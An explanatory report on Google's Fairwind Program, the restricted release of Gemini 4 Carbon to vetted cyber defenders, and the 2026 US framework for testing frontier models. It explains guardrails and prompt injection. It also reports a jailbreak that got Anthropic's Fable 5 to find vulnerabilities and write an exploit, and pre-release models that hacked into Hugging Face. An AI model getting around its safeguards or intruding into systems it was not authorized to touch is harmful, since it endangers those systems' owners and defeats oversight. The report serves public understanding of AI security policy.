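# Google's Fairwind Program and the restricted release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders

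## What Google did, and the terms needed to follow it

Google announced its AI model Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, called it the company's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. At first, only a selected group of cybersecurity defenders, people whose job is to protect computer systems from attack, could use it. Google said developers, businesses and consumers would get it "as soon as possible" but gave no date, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. On 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In practice, this meant paying customers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, lists paying developers,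 businesses and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the US.

Google runs the Fairwind Program, a limited-access program that has given vetted organizations early use of its models for cyber defense since 2 September 2026. The US government organizes a separate voluntary framework under which AI companies may let agencies test new models before release. Accounts of this episode tend to confuse the two, understandably, because Google takes part in the government's testing and, as KIberblick reports, mentioned it when explaining why Carbon's rollout would be cautious.

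Carbon is a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Between 28 October and 10 November it was in restricted release, open only to users Google had chosen. A general release opens a model to developers, businesses and consumers at large, even if they have to pay for it. Defenders' head start is the time they have a model before its general release.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

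A hypothetical company sells booking software to 400 clinics. The program checks that patients have logged in before it shows them an appointment, but it doesn't check that the appointment is theirs. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use, though perhaps nobody has noticed it yet. An exploit is a working method of attacking the system through that flaw, in this case a way to pull up other patients' records. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, here a few lines that add the missing check.

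Now suppose two people search the program for flaws. One tests software for the booking company, and the other wants to sell medical records. Both read through the program asking what a visitor could do that the programmers never meant to allow, and both find the same flaw. Both then check that it works, the tester because her managers will not rush a fix for a problem that may be only theoretical, and the thief because he wants the records. Until she starts writing the patch, they do the same work with the same skill, so an AI model that can help one of them can help the other.

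Such a skill is usually called dual-use, meaning that it serves both defense and attack. *Fairwind Program*, a page for applicants from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, warns that the capabilities of Google's own models can become "an equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands.

After the company releases the patch, each of the 400 clinics still has to install it. Until they all do, the patch can reveal the flaw in the remaining clinics, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed.

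### What guardrails do, and whom they get in the way of

Companies that sell dual-use models limit them with guardrails, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the model released just before Carbon, groups guardrails roughly by when they act: training before release, safeguards while the model is answering, and monitoring and action against accounts after launch. Carbon has the same underlying framework. In *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*, Pogorelec (2026) lists its parts as model training, real-time defenses against misuse, resistance to prompt injection (instructions planted in a document or web page to hijack the model reading it) and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

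None of this removes the model's underlying ability. Pogorelec notes that Google ran Carbon's outside security tests with the guardrails off. The scores therefore measure what the model can do without guardrails, rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

A guardrail filter has little to go on except the request itself. The booking company's tester and the thief might type the same sentence, asking for a demonstration that the missing check exposes records. A loose filter allows both requests, while a strict one blocks both, so the tester loses a day or goes back to doing the job by hand. Finer tuning helps with clumsy requests, but not when the only difference is who is asking and whether they have permission.

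Fairwind partners are the organizations that Google has let into the program. Google DeepMind's terms allow them to carry out authorized threat simulation (a mock attack on systems whose owner has agreed to it), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates by taking it apart) and malware analysis, as long as the purpose is defense or academic research. Defenders do all of this regularly, but to a filter with no information about the user, it resembles preparation for a crime.

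Checking users in advance supplies the missing information. Google runs background checks on organizations that apply, and its Argon report lists Fairwind under "Trusted Access" in the chapter on mitigations, alongside training and monitoring. Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, has tied access to guardrails more closely. According to KIberblick, it loosened the limits on its Mythos model and restricted that model to the partners in its own defender program, Project Glasswing.

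### The reasoning for giving defenders a model first

Vetting lets a company allow defenders to do work that its filters would otherwise block. Google has a separate argument for giving defenders the model before everyone else. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the post that launched Fairwind, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, argues that early access gives defenders "a vital adaptation window to harden their systems" before attackers can exploit the new abilities.

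Spelled out, the argument is a chain:

1. A new model finds flaws faster than people or older models do.
2. Defenders use it before attackers can.
3. Defenders patch the flaws they find.
4. When attackers later get the model, or one as good, they find less.

Each link needs something to be true that might not be.

**Finding flaws faster.** Holding back the new model achieves little unless it goes meaningfully beyond the tools attackers already have. One comparison comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model tuned for security work that Google released in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports Google's results on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the 55 were flaws that no other model identified, which is a real gain. But at least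 one other model found each of the remaining 45, so most of what the restricted model found was within reach of other models.

Speed may matter more than capability, though, because an attacker who can find a flaw in an afternoon instead of a month poses a new problem, even if the flaw is old. In April, early users of restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter that the models were not radically more capable than the previous generation. They thought the important changes were how fast the models worked and how readily they produced proof-of-concept exploits, which are small demonstrations that a flaw can be used in an attack.

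**Defenders first.** This link depends partly on the restriction holding. Google forbids Fairwind partners to share or resell access, which addresses the most obvious leak, but it can't control other companies' models. When Carbon appeared, it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models, with 59 points. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) gives 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index measures overall performance, so it doesn't show whether those rivals were as good at finding flaws. Still, with such a small lead, the defenders' advantage could end as soon as another company releases a comparable model, whatever Google does with Carbon.

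The link also depends on choosing the right defenders. A clinic that gets the model may learn that its booking software is unsafe, but it probably cannot repair software it did not write. With the same access, the company that wrote the software can fix it for all 400 clinics with one patch. Flynn makes this argument for including the large technology platforms, where securing widely used software helps "millions of downstream users at once".

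**Patching** looks like the weakest link. A model can report flaws as fast as someone will pay to run it, but people have to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else, then ship it, and every user has to install it. Google's answer is CodeMender, a software agent that uses a Gemini model to find, check and patch vulnerabilities. Flynn writes that it lets defenders have verified patches ready to deploy in minutes, where manual repair took weeks. If that is right, CodeMender speeds up writing and checking patches. The claim doesn't cover installing them, which is the step that matters for the clinics.

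Others were already worried about the backlog. ThreatBeat (2026), a security briefing, reports that in May House lawmakers from both parties urged the White House's cyber office to plan with industry for a flood of software vulnerabilities that they said could soon come. In August the security company CrowdStrike published its annual report on attacks. The news site CyberScoop, in an item carried on the feed service Pipes (2026), summarized one finding as attackers using AI to weaponize flaws faster than companies can patch them. If so, a head start of a few days mainly helps organizations that can patch within that time. Until a defender finishes patching, it also holds a list of unfixed flaws that an attacker would pay for.

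The last link in the chain assumes that attackers will search the same code and find the same flaws, which will already have been fixed. The V8 comparison gives this mixed support. The models' findings overlapped heavily, which favors a defender who searches first, but the ten flaws that only one model found show that a different model, or perhaps the same one on another run, can find something new. Programmers also keep writing code that contains new flaws. At most, then, attackers will have fewer easy targets at general release.

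Google has a second reason for a restricted release. Pogorelec reports that it planned to use the restricted period to gather feedback from the first users and refine the safeguards before opening Carbon more widely. Better safeguards could have made the model less useful to attackers after the 13 days ended, even if defenders had patched nothing by then.

### Carbon's place in the family, and the order of events

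According to Keverenge, Google still recommends Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, for most coding and knowledge work, while Carbon suits harder jobs because it uses more tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to explore a problem and check its own work. *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists the other two models as Neon, in the middle of the range, and Hydrogen, for fast everyday tasks.

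Carbon's release to selected defenders before paying customers had precedents. Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted cyber-capable models in April, and Google DeepMind (2026) restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July, citing "the dual-use nature of this technology". Argon followed a similar sequence. Some defenders had it by August, when KIberblick reports that Wiz, Google's cloud security business, used it to find flaws in the web programming language PHP on the 19th. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and on 13 October he opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) is the source for the last date below.

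| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gives it to selected organizations, among them Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted partners only |
| June | The US government orders the voluntary testing framework |
| 21 July | Google introduces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners only |
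| August | The US government finalizes the voluntary testing framework |
| 19 August | Wiz finds flaws in PHP with Argon, which Google has not yet announced |
| 2 September | Google launches the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners and a newer security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | General release of Argon |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon and begins its restricted release to selected defenders |
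| 10 November | General release of Carbon |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon; a security variant is to go first to Fairwind partners |

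## April to September 2026: restricted cyber models and the US government's voluntary testing

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at breaking into software for general release, so in April 2026 it gave the model only to certain organizations, including Google. More than three months later, in July, Google followed Anthropic and OpenAI in restricting a cyber model of its own, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. By then, the US government had begun to influence who could use such models.

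| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and date | Anthropic, 7 April | OpenAI, 14 April | Google, 21 July |
| First users | About 50 organizations | Vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers | Governments and trusted partners |
| How they got in | Anthropic chose them | They applied and proved their identity | Google chose them |
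| What they received | Anthropic's strongest model | A version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work | A small model tuned for security |

### Who chose the defenders, and what they got

Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began with organizations whose software is used in much of the world. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They shared up to $100 million of free use.

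The announcement gave examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had patched both before Anthropic described them. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though that count doesn't show how many had been fixed.

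OpenAI favored wider access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, had started in February with automated identity checks for individuals and a few partner organizations. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and added tiers. People who pass the basic check get the ordinary models with fewer refusals on security work. Only the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can also help with reverse engineering.

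OpenAI still vetted the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, but defenders could ask for access. At an event in Washington that month for about 50 federal cyber staff, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the approach would let in organizations such as local water utilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. A water utility would have been an odd fit for Anthropic's first list. But like the clinics, it probably could not patch software it had bought.

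The companies also held back different things. Anyone could buy the ordinary GPT-5.4 with its guardrails on, so OpenAI mainly held back looser guardrails for risky work, plus some extra security training. Anthropic withheld the whole model. Judging by Google's V8 results, Flash Cyber gave its users only a modest advantage over people with the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash. Carbon's restricted release in the autumn was closer to Anthropic's approach, because Google held back its strongest general model.

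Anthropic has since adopted a system closer to OpenAI's. On 6 October it launched an expanded verification program with three tiers, which security teams can apply to, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

### The White House before the June order

At first the companies decided who got access, but that spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says officials were concerned about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

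No formal procedure for such decisions existed yet. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. It said it had first worked closely with partners, the security industry and the US government for several weeks.

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Google was therefore working with government testers before Trump ordered a framework for testing.

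### What Trump ordered on 2 June

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so it binds the agencies and not the companies. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under section 3 it would work like this:

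1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, makes the decision after consulting other officials. Classified tests of the model's cyber abilities set the threshold.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
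3. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, who get early access to help secure critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, though news reports such as Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, usually describe them as running up to public release. If a model goes to defenders first, the order's wording would have the agencies finish before the defenders start, while the looser reading would let both use the model at the same time and lose the company less time. The finished framework may settle the question, but the White House has not published it.

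The length of the review was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Three departments lead the work: Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Trump gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, which BGR says was added after the May draft. Commerce's limited role is a little strange, because its CAISI had the testing agreements with the companies and went on to do much of the visible testing in June and July.

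Other parts of the order address the slow patching that could waste a head start. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws, check what they find and decide which patches come first. It also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Clinics like those in the earlier example might get help this way without joining any company's program.

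The order has no provision for models that do badly in the tests, no pass mark for release and no penalty for companies that don't take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two of the most capable models in the world off the market.

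On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model in two forms: Fable 5, which had strong guardrails and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer guardrails and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

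The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology. It did not formally ban Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's guardrails) that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

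Accounts differ on how serious this was. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official says Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

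Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the company's technical case. Given the same tasks, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests deserve some caution, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, while the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says that it does so in more than 99% of cases. That remedy also fits a narrow jailbreak better than a broad one, because blocking one technique would do little against a jailbreak that bypassed all of the model's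 safeguards.

As a side effect of the fix, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of those requests will come from people trying to make their own software safer.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their guardrails, to lend staff and computing power for testing, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It presented some of these commitments as continuing earlier work, but the timing suggests that the controls may also have played a part.

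### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, and two smaller versions. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers before they got access. OpenAI told them that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that about 20 organizations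 got access, none of which OpenAI named, and that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were allowed to use Mythos 5.

TechSpot reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had raised concerns. Officials believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the technology. The administration's reasoning resembled the argument for giving defenders a model first.

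OpenAI went along but objected that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also thought Sol was less dangerous than the treatment suggested. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the "Critical" level on OpenAI's internal scale for cyber risk. OpenAI added, fairly, that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

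CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, after 13 days. Carbon's restricted release in the autumn also lasted 13 days.

### How voluntary was it?

The White House says the companies decide for themselves. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July described the government as giving GPT-5.6 a green light, an official objected: "No such permission is required or granted". The official said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and cited the June order as proof.

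Celebrating the return of Fable 5 a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the government neither requiring nor granting permission.

The order's text does not resolve this in the companies' favor. Section 3(c) stops officials from treating *section 3* as authority for a licensing requirement, which is narrower than Axios's summary that the order bars any mandatory licensing. Officials keep their powers under other laws, including export control, and section 5 expressly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Section 5 also rules out any legally enforceable right against the government, so a company can't rely on the order in court. If a 30-day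 review ran to 50 days, the developer could complain or withdraw, but it could not sue under the order.

The government cannot delay or block a release just because a developer skips the voluntary review or does badly in it. It can restrict a model under a different law, as it did with Anthropic, which can have the same practical effect. It can also make a request, as it did with OpenAI. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but the request came shortly after officials had shut down Anthropic's newest models on a Friday evening. Fox Business reports that the government had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the new order. Any company watching would have seen a risk in refusing such a request.

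One defense of the administration is that the framework did not exist yet in June, so officials who thought they saw a real danger had to use whatever powers they had. OpenAI itself described its limited preview as a short-term step while it helped to design something repeatable. On this view, the June events show what happens without a voluntary framework, and a working one should make emergency directives rarer. That may turn out to be true. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is more cautious. It calls the order "voluntary in form" and draws attention to the lasting arrangements the order creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window.

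Critics of the June restrictions mostly objected to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the US had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency" (quoted by Roytburg and Nolan). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favor one company over another and nobody could prove it.

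Anthropic made a related complaint. It wants the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release, under a law passed for the purpose and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. But it objected to losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a minor jailbreak. It argued that no company could release a new model under that standard, since no one knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak.

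### The framework finalized in August

The administration met its deadline for the framework, largely in private. On 3 August an official said it was complete, and the next day White House staff went through it with invited companies, including Google. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

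Most of what outsiders know comes from people at or close to that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a model falls under the framework if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A closed model is kept on its developer's own servers or those of chosen partners. The leaked definition does not specify what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk, and the exact cyber threshold is classified, so a developer whose model is near the threshold has to ask whether the framework covers it.

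Companies that take part give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Officials encouraged them to submit versions close to the public release, presumably because tests of a half-trained model would reveal little about the finished one. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of everyone who did. These precautions are sensible because a powerful unreleased model would be a valuable target for theft. Several parts of the administration share the review, so a company may have to address quite different concerns.

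The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. The exemption limits how much the review can help defenders, because attackers get an open model with strong cyber abilities on the same day as everyone else, and no one can take it back.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Forlini reports that Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. The framework's review takes place in the final month before release, so it can't help with harm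 done earlier.

### The complaint about secrecy

Some of the secrecy comes from the order itself, in which Trump directed agencies to classify the tests of cyber ability. There is a decent argument for this, because if the tests were public, foreign governments could learn what the US can measure, and a developer could train a model to stay just under the threshold.

That argument does not obviously extend to the rest. The order does not classify the framework, and observers had expected to see it. Axios reported on 3 August that the White House official responded that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The companies did not get to keep a copy either, and officials at the August meeting did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so participants have been working largely from memory.

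CAISI had published some of its evaluations, including one of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models and how much of the work the public should see.

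Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. McGuire and Thierer both object, although people who want stronger oversight and people who want less usually disagree about AI rules. Secrecy keeps the first group from checking whether the tests are any good and the second from checking whether officials are exceeding their powers.

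Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that smaller labs are unhappy. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework anyway, which makes the complaint less pressing until one of them builds a stronger system.

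In September the document was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed.

### Who is a trusted partner?

The secrecy affects defenders most directly through the list of trusted partners. Under the order, a developer and the government jointly choose these partners to receive a covered model early. A place on the list could give a bank or a power company weeks to check its systems before attackers had the same model. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported confusion outside the administration about the program.

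Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also could not establish whether any allied governments would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Much of the software that a new model might expose also runs in allied countries, so if they were excluded, the defenders of much of the world's infrastructure would have to wait for general release.

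Part of the confusion comes from the term "trusted partners", which has several meanings. Google used it in July for the users it had picked for Flash Cyber. OpenAI used it in June for its roughly 20 preview customers, whose names it had shared with officials. Lutnick used it for the organizations allowed to regain access to Mythos 5. In the order, it means partners whom the company and the government select together. An organization can be a trusted partner in one sense and not in the others, so a place in the Fairwind Program is not the same as a place on the government's list.

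The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was still pressing for changes in October, when it published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects to the list in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) because the title of trusted partner has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organization deserves it. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organization does, and that independent research centers with federal funding check the standards used in the secret tests. Neither change would require the government to reveal the tests. Because the framework and the list are private, officials could have revised either since then without outsiders noticing.

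## September 2026: how the Fairwind Program works

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in AI-powered cyber defense. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that the signatories saw a narrow "defenders' window" before attacks using AI became more sophisticated. Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September, six days after the letter.

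Flynn presented Fairwind as an alternative to two options that each have drawbacks. Security teams could use the largest frontier models, which may cost a lot to run and are hard to control across a big company's code. Or they could use small open-weight models, which can struggle with complicated repairs and leave the team to build its own tools around them. Fairwind partners would instead get CodeMender, a ready-made agent that runs Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small model tuned for security. Flynn emphasized repair, arguing that defenders gain their edge by shortening the time between detecting a flaw and patching it. The argument for a head start also looks weakest on this point.

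Google released the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash to everyone on the day it launched 3.8 Flash Cyber, so defenders did not get the kind of head start they got with Carbon in October. The two models share a common core, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Only partners got the security tuning and looser guardrails. Google gave no date for opening Flash Cyber to the public, and the loose guardrails are a good reason never to do so. Fairwind therefore covers both continuing access to models that outsiders may never get and early access to models that everyone will get soon.

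### The first 650 partners

Google staged access for three groups. The first is governments and national cyber authorities, which protect public networks and services. The second is operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance. The third is core technology platforms, meaning companies whose software many others build on.

At launch, Google said it had more than 650 participating partners around the world. Its announcement shows some partners' logos but does not list the rest. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) names three partners, all technology companies: CrowdStrike; Snowflake, which stores and analyzes companies' data; and Datadog, which monitors software for faults. Google has tended to identify governments and infrastructure operators by category instead of by name. For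 example, when it offered Japan early access in November, Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* described the recipients as government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators.

Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks all praised CodeMender in Google's July publicity, but they may not be Fairwind partners, since customers could already use CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models.

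Google DeepMind offers its cyber models to "a set of" Fairwind partners, which suggests that some of the 650 partners don't have them. Six weeks before the launch, Google described the pilot for the previous cyber model as open to a small set of governments and trusted partners. Either the program grew very quickly or "partner" covers several levels of access. Google has not said how many organizations could use Flash Cyber on the first day, and it has not broken down the 650 by country or priority group.

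There is a case for keeping the partners' names private, because attackers would know from a full list which organizations are likely to hold fresh records of their own unfixed flaws. A count of how many partners are hospitals, ministries or software companies wouldn't create that risk, and it would help outsiders judge whether Google's selection matches its stated priorities.

### From application to login

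To join, the company that sells booking software to 400 clinics would start with its Google Cloud account team. If it isn't a Google Cloud customer, the program page directs it to instructions for becoming one.

Google then runs a background check on the company's security history and its record of ethical operations. It hasn't published what would count against an applicant. A company that lost patient data to hackers two years ago might look like a poor risk, or like a company that especially needs help. Google promises to respond as soon as it can to eligible applicants who meet its criteria, but a company can't tell in advance whether it meets them.

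If Google accepts the company, the contract sets conditions on who can use the model and how:

- Only internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access. (Penetration testers attack their own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.)
- Each person logs in individually, using a phishing-resistant method such as a physical security key, which a fake login page cannot copy.
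- The company must control access and keep track of which employees use the model and what they do with it.
- It may not share, redistribute or sell access.

These rules mainly guard against stolen logins and careless or dishonest employees, both real dangers because a login to a model with loose guardrails would be worth money to a criminal. The partner has to do much of the work. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* listed better identity management and audit logs among the features Google still planned to add. A partner that joined before Google added them would have had to keep more of the records itself.

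Once logged in, the tester can ask for things the ordinary model might refuse, such as a working exploit for the missing check in the booking software. Requesting an exploit for a competitor's live system would break Fairwind's rules, because the competitor has not agreed to a simulated attack. The program also allows academic research, which is harder to reconcile with the access rule. A university's own security staff could qualify, but a professor who studies malware may not count as part of an internal security team.

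### How CodeMender gets from a suspicion to a patch

CodeMender is a harness, meaning a set of prompts, tools and instructions that turns a general model into an agent for a particular job. It started as a research project. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that in its first six months it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google Cloud offered customers a preview version in July 2026.

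CodeMender consists of a client, which runs on the customer's computer, and an agent, which runs on Google's servers and calls whichever Gemini model the customer has chosen. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, CodeMender works in three stages: find, verify and fix.

To **find** flaws, someone at the booking company points CodeMender at the code or gives it a list of suspected ones from another security scanner. The agent traces how data moves through the program. In this case, it would follow a request for an appointment from the web page to the database and detect that nothing along the way checks whether the patient asking is the one who made the booking.

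Google bases its case for small models on the enormous number of such paths in large programs. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) argue that one expensive call to a huge model can become a bottleneck. CodeMender instead calls the small model repeatedly to explore more of the code, then combines the results into a single report.

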